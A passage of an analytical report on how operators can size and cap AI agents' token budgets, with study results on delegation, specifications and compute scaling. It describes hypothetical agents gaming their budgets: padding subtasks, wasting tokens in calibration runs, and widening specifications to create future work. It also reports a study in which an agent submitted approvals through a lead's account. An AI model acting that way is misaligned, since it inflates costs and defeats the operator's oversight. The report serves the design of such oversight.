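| GLM-5.3-Flash | 50.6% | 26.9% | +1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% | 39.3% | −4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.8% | 50.5% | +10.2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9.0% | 79.7% | +3.6 |

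The models that rarely started unnecessary helpers also tended not to start useful ones, so much of the difference between the models seems to be in how readily they delegate. GPT-5.6 Sol started helpers on about 92% of the tasks that needed them and 93.5% of the tasks that didn't, so an operator couldn't tell whether a task needed a helper from the model's decision to start one.

The choice of available helpers mattered as much as the model. With one general explorer and one general editor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash over-delegated on 9.0% of the tasks and under-delegated on 52.8%. When the researchers replaced these helpers with six specialists, over-delegation rose to 57.1% and under-delegation fell to 16.8%. When they kept the general helpers but required a planning step first, over-delegation was 61.0% and under-delegation was 15.7%. The tasks were the same in each case, so the number of helpers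 an agent starts can't be a direct measure of need.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much better when given the researchers' plan, with an over-delegation rate of 1.3% and an under-delegation rate of 2.2%. It could evidently follow a good plan for dividing the work, even though it was bad at making one.

Even so, its cost on the tasks it solved was about 3.2 times that of working alone, calculated from the benchmark's cost score. Its success rate was about the same, and it took about 13% fewer critical steps, which count only the slowest helper in each parallel group. The researchers designed their plans to save time and keep the main agent's history short, not to save money. An operator who can wait would probably want helpers on fewer than 89 of the tasks.

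A single unnecessary helper can take more steps than an agent working alone needs for the whole task. In one literature review, the researchers' plan called for five helpers to search different topics and the main agent to then write the report. DeepSeek-V4-Flash started the five helpers but gave the writing to a sixth. That helper took 70 steps, while the same model working alone had finished the entire task in 51.

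None of these agents gained a larger budget by starting helpers, so the results are evidence of misjudgement rather than padding. Training may encourage agents to over-delegate. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trains an agent with a reward that includes a bonus for making enough calls in parallel, although another part of the reward favours efficiency. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot AI also rewarded parallel work when it trained Kimi K2.5, which can start up to 100 helpers. The company's later model, Kimi K3, had one of the lowest rates of over-delegation in the benchmark, so if it was trained in a similar way, such training doesn't always lead to over-delegation.

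Kimi K2.5's developers used critical steps, the number of steps in the longest chain of work, to distinguish real parallel progress from padding. Splitting a job improves this measure only if it shortens that chain. But critical steps are a poor basis for a token budget, because 100 helpers working in parallel for 20 steps each add only 20 critical steps while using 2,000 steps' worth of tokens.

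### When splitting a task helps

Splitting can also reduce the number of tokens a job needs, because each agent then has a shorter history to reread. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, work out when this happens. They draw a job as a graph that links each step to every earlier step whose result it needs. They argue that an agent should hand work to a helper only at a bridge, which is a link whose removal would split the graph in two.

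Suppose a job has eight steps, and each adds 500 tokens to the history. A single agent rereads 14,000 tokens in total. If two agents take four steps each, each rereads 3,000 tokens of its own history. If the second agent also needs one 500-token result from the first at all four of its steps, that adds 2,000 tokens, for a total of 8,000. But if it needs all four of the first agent's results at every step, it rereads 8,000 tokens of results instead of 2,000, and the total is 14,000, the same as for a single agent. The split then saves no rereading, and the handover uses more tokens.

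Yuan and colleagues prove that splitting at a bridge never increases the amount of rereading if the agent knows in advance how the whole job will go. Real agents have to guess where the bridges are. The researchers' method uses the results so far to decide when to start a helper.

They tested the new method on two models, with similar results. On a set of command-line tasks whose steps depend heavily on one another, a single DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent solved 77%. Three existing multi-agent methods solved 67–71% and used 12–31% more input tokens. The new method solved 76%. On everyday tasks with more separable parts, the new method scored 71.8, compared with 53.6 for the single agent, and used about the same number of tokens.

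Adding more agents made the results worse. On the everyday tasks, raising the limit from four agents to six cut the score to 64.0 and used 90% more input tokens. Keeping the limit at four but letting helpers start their own helpers cut the score to 66.4 and used 41% more input tokens. The tasks had an average of 2.82 bridges, which would divide them into about four parts, so the theory predicts roughly this result.

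An operator could in principle use the number of separable parts to limit the number of helpers. But the researchers identified the true bridges only after the work was finished, and the agents' predictions were far from perfect. For a new kind of job, the operator still needs someone to divide up the work.

### A fixed list of subtasks

Chen and colleagues give this task to the operator's own system. Their design works as follows:

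1. Before the job starts, the system loads a fixed graph of subtasks. It specifies what each one must achieve, which tools the agent may use and which other subtasks must come first. The agent can plan freely within a subtask, but it can't add one that carries a budget.
2. When the earlier subtasks are complete, the next one receives a single token allowance. Restarting the subtask, renaming it or giving it to another agent doesn't bring a new allowance.
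3. When the agent finishes, the system checks the business records, such as the status of an order. It ignores the agent's own claim to have finished, and it unlocks the next subtask only if the records pass the check.
4. If a subtask runs out of tokens or fails, any retry draws on a reserve that the whole job shares. In the experiments this was 10% of the total budget, with at most three retries per job. The reserve never refills.

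The allowance comes from past runs in which nothing went wrong. For each past job, the researchers took the number of tokens that its most demanding subtask required. They then found the figure that covered 95% of the jobs and adjusted it by testing it on jobs they had left out of the calculation. The rule is

allowance = 1.02 × the larger of the calibrated figure and the most that the subtask's first call could use

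This protects against all the methods of inflating the subtask count. An agent gets no extra tokens for splitting work more finely or adding helpers, extra checks have to fit within the existing allowance, and repeated attempts use up the shared reserve.

However, the allowance is a limit, not an estimate of need. Each model has one calibrated figure for a whole area of work, such as airline bookings, so an easy subtask gets nearly as much as the hardest. If that figure were 4,000 tokens for the invoice agent and no first call could use more, each of the four subtasks would get 4,080. That comes to 32.6 million tokens a month, more than the 30 million the agent asked for. Unspent tokens return to the operator's pool once the system has verified the work, but a wasteful agent might leave few unspent. The operator could calibrate each kind of subtask separately, but that would take more trial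 runs. Even then, the operator would need a cap on the total, which the design includes.

The researchers built this system to stop outsiders from running up an agent's bill. In the attacks they consider, someone tampers with the information or error messages that tools return, so that the agent reads too much or keeps retrying. They didn't test it against an agent that tries to get a larger budget. Such an agent could, for example, waste tokens during the calibration runs if it knew that those runs would determine its budget.

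The controls did little harm on ordinary tasks. The researchers ran 127 simulated customer-service and office tasks with and without the controls. With Qwen3.8-Flash, the success rate was 76% either way and token use rose by 0.2%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the success rate rose from 83% to 86% and token use fell by 1.4%. The rise in success was only about four tasks, so it could easily be chance. The change in Qwen's token use varied by task type, with a 9.1% increase on telecom tasks and a 20% decrease on banking tasks.

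But the agents without the controls had the same fixed list of subtasks. The experiment therefore shows that the allowances and checks do little harm once someone has written a good list, though it didn't test what an operator loses by fixing the list.

### Subtasks that nobody foresaw

Real work often turns up unexpected subtasks. The invoice agent may find that two suppliers have merged and that the bank details on an invoice no longer match the record. Someone should confirm the new details before the company pays. If a fixed list of subtasks doesn't include that check, the agent has to fit it into an existing allowance, skip it or stop. Anthropic makes the same objection about research, where each finding can change what the agent should look for next.

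Yuan and colleagues tested a version of their method that fixed the graph of subtasks before the work began. With up to four agents, it scored 55.0 on research reports, compared with 55.2 for the flexible version. On the everyday tasks, which vary more, it scored 68.9, compared with 71.8.

On varied tasks, the fixed and flexible versions both fell by nearly 8 points between four agents and six, so the paper's claim that the fixed version struggles as the number of agents grows applies about equally to the flexible one. Fixing the graph therefore lowered scores by about 3 points on the varied tasks and by almost nothing on the reports. The loss may have been small partly because fixing the subtasks doesn't fix the steps within them, so a helper assigned to one topic could presumably still follow up whatever it found. The system itself also seems to have written the graphs, and a person might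 write better or worse ones.

An operator can still allow for unexpected work by letting the agent propose new subtasks, each of which receives a budget only if a person approves it. This suits large jobs with a few expensive surprises, such as rebuilding the company's accounts system. It would be wasteful for invoices, because two minutes of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour costs $1, which would buy the tokens for about 36 invoices at $2.80 per million. The reviewer should check the evidence behind a proposal, such as the two sets of bank details, as well as the agent's description. Approved additions also give the agent some influence over the specification.

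A reserve works better for small, frequent surprises. If 5% of invoices each need another 10,000 tokens, the agent will use about 1 million extra tokens in an average month. If the surprises are independent, a reserve of 1.2 million will be enough in nearly all months. When attacks interrupted the work in experiments by Chen and colleagues, the success rate was 55–64% with a reserve and 21–31% without one, depending on the attack. The agents used less than 40% of the reserve. But that reserve covered only retries of subtasks already on the list. If the invoice agent can also use its reserve for new subtasks, the operator needs evidence from outside the agent that they are necessary, such as a mismatch in the supplier records. A reserve also works poorly for a one-off project, where a single surprise can be larger than the original job.

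The operator can avoid counting subtasks by allocating tokens for verified results. For example, the agent receives 10,000 tokens for each correctly processed invoice, whether it divides the work into four subtasks or 40. Because it needs tokens before it has finished any invoices, the operator could start the agent with 1 million, enough for 100 invoices, and add more as invoices pass the check. The agent can then do an unforeseen subtask without asking, but it runs short if it wastes tokens.

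This suits repetitive work with results that are easy to check. The check has to cover quality, because a record that an invoice was paid doesn't show that the agent compared it with the delivery note. The agent may also process the simple invoices and leave the difficult ones, unless the operator pays more for difficult invoices or pays only for a complete batch.

Setting a token allowance for each result is harder when success depends partly on luck. Suppose each attempt to fix a software fault takes 2 million tokens and has a one in four chance of working. A successful repair then takes an average of 8 million tokens, so an allowance of 2 million would usually run out before the agent succeeded. The operator has to estimate the chance of success to set a fair allowance. Even a fair allowance can be too small for a single repair, so this method works better for budgets that cover many repairs.

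In open-ended research, the operator may not know in advance what a good result looks like. The operator can release the budget in stages, for example 2 million tokens at a time, and have a person read the findings before approving the next stage. The reviewer makes a few large decisions instead of approving every subtask, and the agent can waste at most 2 million tokens between reviews.

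## Whether an agent can shape the specification it is measured by

An operator who estimates the size of a job from its specification can ignore the agent's list of subtasks. But if the agent helped write the specification, it can add extra work there instead. The specification is then no longer a measure independent of the agent, even if a person has approved every line.

The six-point invoice feature from the earlier example would get 2.4 million tokens at 400,000 per point. If the agent drafts the specification and adds a monthly report and a search page, each with an Entry, a Read and an Exit, the feature has 12 points and a budget of 4.8 million tokens. The operator asked for neither addition but may find both sensible.

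Agents now draft, clarify and revise many of the specifications they work from. How far an operator can still rely on a specification depends mostly on how much of it human approvers change or reject.

### Specifications that the agent drafts

GitHub's Spec Kit is a set of commands and templates for writing a specification before an agent writes any code. According to GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, the user gives a high-level prompt, and the agent generates the full specification and then a detailed technical plan. Each document is the basis for the next, according to the tool's documentation, so a requirement the agent adds to the specification will probably reappear in the plan and the task list.

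notes.muthu.co's *Spec-Driven Development with spec-kit* (2026) gives an example in which the user wrote one sentence, asking a system that created only tasks to create bugs, stories and epics too. The tool expanded it into user stories, acceptance scenarios, edge cases, functional requirements and success criteria. Much of this may only spell out what the user meant, but the user didn't write it.

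Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners and analysed 266 public software projects. Agents had drafted the specifications of nearly all the interviewees. The researchers also compared the approval that five tools prescribe:

| Tool | Approval by the user | Median words per specification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenSpec | None required | 334 for a proposed change |
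| Spec Kit | The user starts each step | 1,286 |
| Kiro | Between phases | 877 |
| Conductor | The specification, the plan and each phase | 290 |
| MoAI-ADK | The specification, before coding starts | 1,745 |

Approval protects the operator only if someone reads the specification. Seven of the interviewees read theirs in full, seven read them partly or skimmed, and five left the review mainly to other agents. The interviewees had volunteered to talk about specifications, so they are probably more careful than most.

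People also tend to accept plans. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), 24 people used a spreadsheet agent that proposed a plan before it changed anything. Only 10 of them changed the first plan, two by editing it directly in the interface. The agent had asked questions first, so some of the others may have accepted the plan because it was right. A participant in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) doubted that people need to see the whole plan "as long as the job gets done."

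People edit more when they use a tool built for editing. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) reports 24 edits to agents' messages in eight sessions with such a tool, and some of those edits changed the plan's goal.

A longer specification did not bring the agent a larger budget in any of these studies, so they don't show that agents inflate their drafts. They do suggest that an inflated draft would have a good chance of being accepted.

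### Questions and reports that widen the job

An agent can also add requirements by asking about them. Participants in the spreadsheet study directly answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and those answers contained 44% of all the requirements they stated. They stated another 14% only after the agent had started editing the spreadsheet.

The questions seem to have been useful. Participants who planned first used an average of 1.4 turns to correct the result, compared with 2.2 for those whose agent started work at once, although planning first took about a minute and a half longer overall. Some of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed also said that drafting a specification with an agent had clarified their intentions. But an agent's question can suggest an unnecessary requirement in the same way that it can remind the operator of a forgotten one, and the operator may agree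 to both.

Once work has started, the agent can report that the requirements are incomplete. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) examines the records of nine features in seven projects. Abdo and Brom ran all of them with Claude Code, under a procedure that required their approval at every stage. The procedure had no rule for changing the task list during a run, but the coordinating agents added numbered amendments, which Abdo and Brom approved.

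The same procedure required the coordinating agent to stop whenever a check found a change that wasn't declared in any task. The agent recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four cases. Most of the changes came from Abdo and Brom's requests during the run or from the software environment, so an operator shouldn't attribute all growth in a job to the agent. Their experience is weak evidence about other users, who may know the procedure less well.

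Jones's figure of 2% growth a month covers software projects in general and doesn't show who proposed the additions. There seems to be no published growth rate for jobs in which an agent can propose its own requirements. One would be hard to calculate from the public projects. Agarwal and colleagues found only one recorded edit for 81.5% of specification files, but that count can understate growth because many projects write a new file for each change and the histories lose earlier edits when a file moves.

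### When earlier work becomes the next specification

Five of the 21 interviewees had derived specifications from existing code. If an agent wrote that code, its past choices become part of the new specification without anyone proposing them again.

Suppose the agent added the monthly report in January. In March the company starts receiving invoices in euros, and the operator asks for a specification of everything that has to change. The report's three data movements now have to handle two currencies, so they add three points and 1.2 million tokens to the March budget. Every later change that touches the report can add to the budget in the same way. An operator who never wanted the report would save those tokens by deleting it, but a specification drawn from the code makes the report look like a requirement.

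Human developers do something similar. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of earlier research, reports that developers who anchor on an existing solution when reusing material tend to include unnecessary functionality.

The problem of a system changing its own inputs predates today's agents. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied it in small learning programs in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers, and the best prediction for both was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became less variable at the next step, and so easier to predict.

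Programs with ordinary training made the honest prediction. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several programs side by side and periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. The loop didn't change what counted as a good prediction, but it rewarded programs for results over a longer period, and many learned to make their future task easier.

An agent that trains on single tasks may similarly have no incentive to leave itself work for later. Its developer could create that incentive by selecting agents for the total budget or revenue they earn over months. This is an inference from much simpler programs, and nobody seems to have tested it on agents that write specifications.

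As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the programs through separate copies of the environment so that none benefited from the changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in a simulation of news recommendation. An operator could try it by having a different agent maintain each feature. The new agent would have to learn the code first, and if it were a copy of the old one, it might add the same unnecessary report.

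### Estimates that anchor the person sizing the job

An agent can influence a person's judgement of a job's size without changing the specification, if that person has seen the agent's estimate. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to move towards a number they have just seen, even when they know it is irrelevant.

*The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2008) describes an experiment in which software professionals estimated how long the same system would take. Some read that the customer expected it to take 1,000 hours, and others read 50 hours. Both groups also read that the customer knew very little about the matter and that they should not let the customer's figure affect their estimates. Science Norway's *This makes us miss the mark in completion time* describes experiments by Erik Løhre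 in which the number appeared in a question, such as whether the job would take less than 1,000 hours.

| Experiment | Number shown | Average estimate with it | Average estimate without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jørgensen | 1,000 hours | 555 hours | 456 hours |
| Jørgensen | 50 hours | 99 hours | 456 hours |
| Løhre | 1,000 hours | 160 hours | 40 hours |
| Løhre | 10 hours | 30 hours | About 60 hours |

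A high number raised the estimate by about a fifth in one case and fourfold in the other. None of Jørgensen's participants felt that the number had affected them much, so the operator would learn little by asking the person who sizes the job whether they ignored the agent's request.

*Is it Possible to Disregard Obsolete Requirements?* (2021) points out that many experiments of this kind had only around 20 participants each. They also gave people little time. In *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, Jørgensen and Grimstad (2011) therefore paid 46 software companies to estimate five projects under normal conditions, and gave some of the companies, chosen at random, altered specifications. All the alterations lowered the median estimate, but only a demand for fast delivery had a large and statistically significant effect. It cut the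 median from 214 hours to 142, according to Jørgensen's slides, although a rushed job should if anything take more effort.

The length of a specification affected estimates more in the laboratory than in real work. Students given a one-page specification estimated 117 hours on average, while those given the same text spread over seven pages estimated 173. Among the companies, the median estimate was 295 hours for a three-page version and 330 for a 12-page one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When an agent writes a long document, its length alone may therefore mislead an experienced estimator only slightly.

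An agent's forecast could have more influence than its page count. Jørgensen and Grimstad conclude in *Human Biases in Forecasting of Work-Effort*, an abstract on the same experiment, that wholly irrelevant information had little effect on the companies, but information that was relevant to the work and misleading about the effort could have a large effect. A forecast from an agent that has opened the invoices seems closer to the second kind. However, the companies never saw a figure that was too high, and no study seems to have tested how people estimate a job after an agent has given its estimate.

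Warning people about anchoring reduces its effect but doesn't eliminate it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018) asked some developers whether they had written more than one line of code an hour on their last project, and others whether they had written fewer than 200. They then asked both groups for their actual rate. The median answer was 10 lines after the low number and 100 after the high one. Among developers who had just attended a two-to-three-hour workshop on such biases, the medians were 10 and 30. The researchers recruited the workshop groups separately, so differences between companies may explain part of the improvement.

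### Safeguards and the information they lose

The simplest safeguard is to estimate the size of the job before the agent sees it, so that the agent's draft, questions and forecast can't affect the first budget. But the estimate then misses any requirements those questions would have brought out, which could be most of the job. If participants in the spreadsheet study had fixed their requirements before the agent was involved, they might have missed up to 58% of them (the 44% that came in answers and the 14% that came later). They would probably have missed fewer, because people who expect no questions may write more at the start.

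The operator could recover some of this by having a separate copy of the agent ask the questions, then estimating the job's size without the agent that will do it. Like a copy used for trial runs, this copy would gain nothing from a bigger job, but it could share the original's wasteful habits.

Another safeguard is to keep the operator's first statement and compare every later clause with it. In the example from notes.muthu.co, a clause about creating bugs follows from the user's sentence, while a clause about converting old tasks into bugs would not. The comparison is quick for large additions like the monthly report but works poorly for details, since an operator who asks for an amount to pay may never mention the error message that the clerk needs when a record is missing. First statements can also be wrong, and several interviewees worked out what they wanted only as they built it, so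 the operator should be able to revise the statement as long as the old version stays on record.

If the operator records who wrote each clause, they can size the job twice, once with all the clauses and once with only those a person wrote. The feature with the report and the search page would be 12 points with all the clauses and six with only the person's. The operator then knows that 2.4 million tokens depend on the agent's suggestions and can concentrate on those suggestions.

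Ordinary file histories probably won't show which parts of a specification came from the agent. Agarwal and colleagues found a single author in the histories of 98.3% of the specification files they examined, even though agents draft many specifications, so the histories seem to name whoever saved the file. The software would have to label each clause as it was written and store the agent's question beside any answer that created a requirement. Otherwise, the agent's idea would look like the operator's own. Labeling a clause doesn't remove it, but a hurried reviewer might reject good clauses because an agent wrote them.

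Blind sizing deals with anchoring. Comparing several remedies, Jørgensen and Grimstad (2008), in *Avoiding Irrelevant and Misleading Information When Estimating Development Effort*, found that the only really effective one was never to see the misleading information. Jørgensen's slides describe how to do this:

1. One person removes misleading and unimportant material from the specification.
2. Another person, who doesn't know what result anyone hopes for, estimates the most likely effort.
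3. That person then reads the less important material and changes the estimate only for a very good reason.

For the invoice job, the first person would remove the agent's request for 30 million tokens. But the agent may have had a good reason for the figure, such as a large number of poor scans. The first person should pass on the claim about the scans, which someone can check, but not the number. Blind sizing also takes two people's time, which is hard to justify for a job that costs a few dollars. And it doesn't remove work already in the specification, because a person who hasn't seen the agent's estimate will still count the monthly report.

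Finally, the operator can treat additions to the specification like new subtasks and fund each one only after a person approves it separately. As with spending limits, the agent must not be able to give that approval itself. Abdo and Brom cite a study of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to review each change. For 71 of the 263 changes merged under this rule, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

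Even with separate approval, a job can grow in small steps. Twenty additions, each 5% of the original size, will double the job, though each one looks too small to dispute. The reviewer should therefore see the running total next to the original size.

The rule may also discourage an agent from reporting a missing requirement, because it would have to fit any unapproved work into its existing budget. The operator could tell the agent to report the gap and leave the work alone, as Abdo and Brom's procedure required the helper agents to do with any problem outside their task. A different agent could then do the approved work with its own budget. The agent that reported the gap would neither gain nor lose tokens, though the second agent would have to reread much of the same material.

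### Two questions about the same invoices

Suppose the operator's first statement is "Pay suppliers for what they delivered, at the agreed price." The specification has the usual four steps for each invoice and a standard of 10,000 tokens. Before it starts, the agent might ask either of these questions:

- Should each invoice be compared with the purchase order and the delivery note?
- Should each invoice be compared with the supplier's two previous invoices, in case the company pays for the same goods twice?

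Each check reads two more records per invoice, which raises the monthly budget from 20 million to 30 million tokens. Both questions are polite, specific and apparently in the company's interest. An operator who keeps the first statement as a reference could justify either question, because paying twice for one delivery also breaks the rule.

But suppose the accounts software already rejects any invoice that repeats a supplier's earlier invoice number. The second check would then mostly repeat work that costs no tokens at all. The operator can find this out by asking the accounts department, or by having a separate copy of the agent run both checks on last month's 2,000 invoices. At $2.80 per million tokens, each check would cost $28. The results, again invented, might look like this:

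| | Purchase order and delivery note | Two previous invoices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra tokens per month | 10 million | 10 million |
| Overpayments found that nothing else had caught | 40 | 0 |
| Money the company would have saved | $2,000 | $0 |

The operator should have a person confirm a few of the 40 overpayments, then fund the first check and probably refuse the second. The second check could still be worthwhile, even though it caught nothing in a month. If a supplier sent a duplicate under a new number once every five years and it cost the company $5,000, the check would be worth its cost of about $1,680 over that time. The company's payment records are a better guide to such rare losses than the trial.

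The trial doesn't show why the agent asked. An agent that knew nothing about the accounts software could have asked the second question in good faith. A long record might help explain its motive. If the agent's approved additions rarely catch anything, and it never asks whether it could skip a step, the operator has reason to be more skeptical of its next suggestion.

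## Whether there is a definite amount that an agent needs

Almost any extra check, such as comparing an invoice with the supplier's previous ones, has some chance of finding an error. So an agent that asks for 30 million tokens can often truthfully say that it would do slightly better work than with 20 million. If results keep improving with more compute, there is no definite amount that the agent needs.

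### Results that keep improving

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents far larger token budgets than tests normally allow. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks were solved only when agents had more than 10 million tokens.

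*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual budget for each of five benchmarks with a larger one, averaging over six models. The gains from the larger budget varied greatly between kinds of work.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
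| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On HealthBench, using over 600 times as many tokens barely improved results. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems. The scoring method also favored large budgets, because a model could submit up to 999 answers and the researchers counted only its best one. When they instead scored only the first or last answer, results fell on most of the benchmarks. An operator who can't tell which of several answers is right will therefore gain less from extra tokens than the table shows.

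The strongest evidence that an agent's need has no limit comes from problems with no known best answer, such as making a program run as fast as possible. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) gave four agents 100 million tokens for each of 14 such problems, and all four were still finding better solutions at the largest budgets. Luck alone would be expected to bring some improvement. If an agent makes ten independent attempts and then 100 more, the best of the 100 will beat the best of the ten with a probability of 10/11, and the probability is the same for every further tenfold increase.

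But these odds don't measure how much better the new solution is. Liu and colleagues mention the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, where improving the score from 2.634 to 2.635 set a record. A mathematician might pay for millions of attempts to gain that 0.001, but a company that packs cans into boxes would not.

A single task may also have a more definite requirement than these averages suggest. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that an agent's successes on any one task tend to fall within a fairly narrow range of token totals. The average success rate over many tasks keeps rising because each larger budget lets the agent complete a few more of them.

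AISI also found that the fewest tokens any agent used to solve a task rose with the time a skilled person would need. Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, those that would take a person ten times as long took roughly five to ten times as many tokens. This is stronger support for estimating token use from human hours than the weak correlation on SWE-bench Verified, probably because these tasks vary much more in length. AISI cautions that individual tasks differ significantly from the trend, so the trend is still a poor basis for budgeting a single job.

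### Extra machine resources

The same question applies to memory and processor time. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of both for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports runs of one Claude model on the benchmark under six settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit.

Raising the limit to about three times the recommendation mainly prevented crashes. The share of runs that failed for technical reasons fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but scores changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Scores began to rise above that level. Removing the limit added almost 4 points, while technical failures fell by only another 1.6 percentage points.

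The agent used the extra memory for methods that required more of it. In one statistics task, some models began by installing a large collection of standard software, which under a tight limit used up the memory before they had written any code. Other models wrote the necessary mathematics themselves and needed much less memory. An agent that asks for more memory for such a task may be right that it would fail without it, even though a competent method would succeed with less.

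An operator who tested only one small increase could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion, because doubling the memory would have seemed useless even though removing the limit helped. It is safer to test several budgets, including at least one much larger than the operator expects to grant.

### Need as a point on a curve

An agent's results can keep improving as it uses more tokens, but it stops needing more once the improvement is no longer worth the price. The operator can look for that point by plotting results against budget.

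Suppose the invoice agent always processes all 2,000 invoices but checks them less carefully when it has fewer tokens. Each additional correct invoice is worth $2 to the company. The operator uses a more expensive model than in the earlier examples, so a million tokens now costs $10.

| Budget | Correct invoices | Value of the extra correct invoices | Cost of the extra tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
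| 15 million | 1,700 | | |
| 20 million | 1,960 | $520 | $50 |
| 25 million | 1,975 | $30 | $50 |

Raising the budget from 15 to 20 million is clearly worthwhile, but raising it again to 25 million is not, even though the agent would do better work. Of these three budgets, the agent therefore needs 20 million.

The operator can also reject the request for 30 million tokens without testing that amount. At 20 million, only 40 invoices are still wrong. Even if another 10 million tokens corrected all of them, the company would gain $80 and pay $100.

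The operator can reach this answer without knowing exactly what a correct invoice is worth. Raising the budget to 20 million is worthwhile if the value is more than about 19 cents, and raising it to 25 million is worthwhile only if the value is more than $3.33. Anyone who puts the value between those figures will therefore choose 20 million. The amount needed is much less definite where the curve bends gradually, because a small change in the value then changes the best budget a lot.

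A METR post on ways to measure ability (2026) describes the general rule. The operator states how much each level of performance is worth, subtracts the cost of reaching it, and picks the budget with the largest difference. Comparing total value with total cost avoids the mistake of stopping at the first budget increase that isn't worth its cost, when a later one might be.

### How the operator's values change the need

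If a wrong invoice costs the company $5 instead of $2, the step to 25 million tokens is worth $75 and the agent needs 25 million. The price of tokens also matters. At the $2.80 per million in the earlier examples, that step costs only $14, so it is worth taking even if a wrong invoice costs only $2. An agent's need can therefore change when a provider cuts its prices, even if the agent, the invoices and the curve stay the same.

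Raising the required success rate can greatly increase the number of tokens an agent needs. *FC-SWE* (2026) trained a coding agent to recover from failed attempts and compared it with the original model. The trained version used about 3.2 million tokens per task to solve 50% of the tasks and 5.1 million to solve 60%, a rise of about 60%. The original went from 8.2 million to 13.6 million, a rise of about 66%. METR adds that the last few points of success can be worth more than earlier ones. A company that has to recheck everything by hand until the agent is almost perfect gains little when the success rate goes from 40% to 45% and a great deal when it goes from 95% to 100%.

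The best method can change with the budget too. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 worked on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens, it solved 80% by making independent attempts and keeping the best, and 58% by repeatedly revising its answer after feedback. With 5,000 tokens, it solved 78% with independent attempts and 93% with revision. An operator who tested only one of these methods would underestimate the agent's success rate at some budgets.

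Using more compute can lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two small models, now well behind the frontier, on competition mathematics, and their accuracy fell once they used more than about 12,000 tokens. For those models and problems, there was a definite limit to how many tokens were useful, however much the operator valued accuracy.

When a task either succeeds or fails and the operator can try again, the useful figure is the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, this cost fell as the budget per attempt grew, then rose again as the extra tokens went into attempts that had already gone wrong. Suppose an attempt to repair a software fault succeeds 5% of the time with 1 million tokens, 25% with 2 million and 40% with 4 million. If every attempts uses its full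 budget, a success takes an average of 20 million tokens with the smallest budget, 8 million with the middle one and 10 million with the largest, so 2 million per attempt is the best of the three.

That calculation assumes every retry has the same chance of success. If some faults can't be repaired with fewer than 4 million tokens, as Jorgensen and colleagues suggest, an agent limited to 2 million per attempt could retry them forever without succeeding. The operator should raise the budget after a few failures.

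### Learning the curve from trial runs

To learn the curve for the invoices, the operator could take 200 from last month and have a person work out the correct result for each. Three separate copies of the agent would then each process all 200, one with 7,500 tokens per invoice, one with 10,000 and one with 12,500. These amounts correspond to 15, 20 and 25 million tokens a month. The three runs would use 6 million tokens in total, which would cost $60.

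If the rates match the table, the copies get about 170, 196 and 197 or 198 invoices right. The first gap is nearly five standard errors wide, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The second is far too small to measure with 200 invoices, and measuring it would take about 2,300. That test would cost over $500 in tokens, plus the reviewer's time, to settle a choice worth $20 a month, so the operator should stop at 20 million. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool based on a similar principle, which repeats test runs where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

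The operator should run a separate copy of the agent for each budget and tell each copy how much it has. METR points out that this can give a different curve from running one copy with 12,500 tokens and recording its progress after 7,500, although the single run would use fewer tokens. An agent that expects a small budget may skip optional checks from the start, while one that expects a large budget may still be preparing after using the same number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured their curves along single runs, so they may have underestimated what the models could do when told they had a small budget. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is in practice.

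Short runs can replace some long ones. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart from just 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens, whereas their full test needed 535 runs of up to 50 million tokens each. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a newer model would solve. Short runs therefore seem better for comparing two agents than for finding out what an agent would achieve with a much larger budget.

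### What one cheap run can predict

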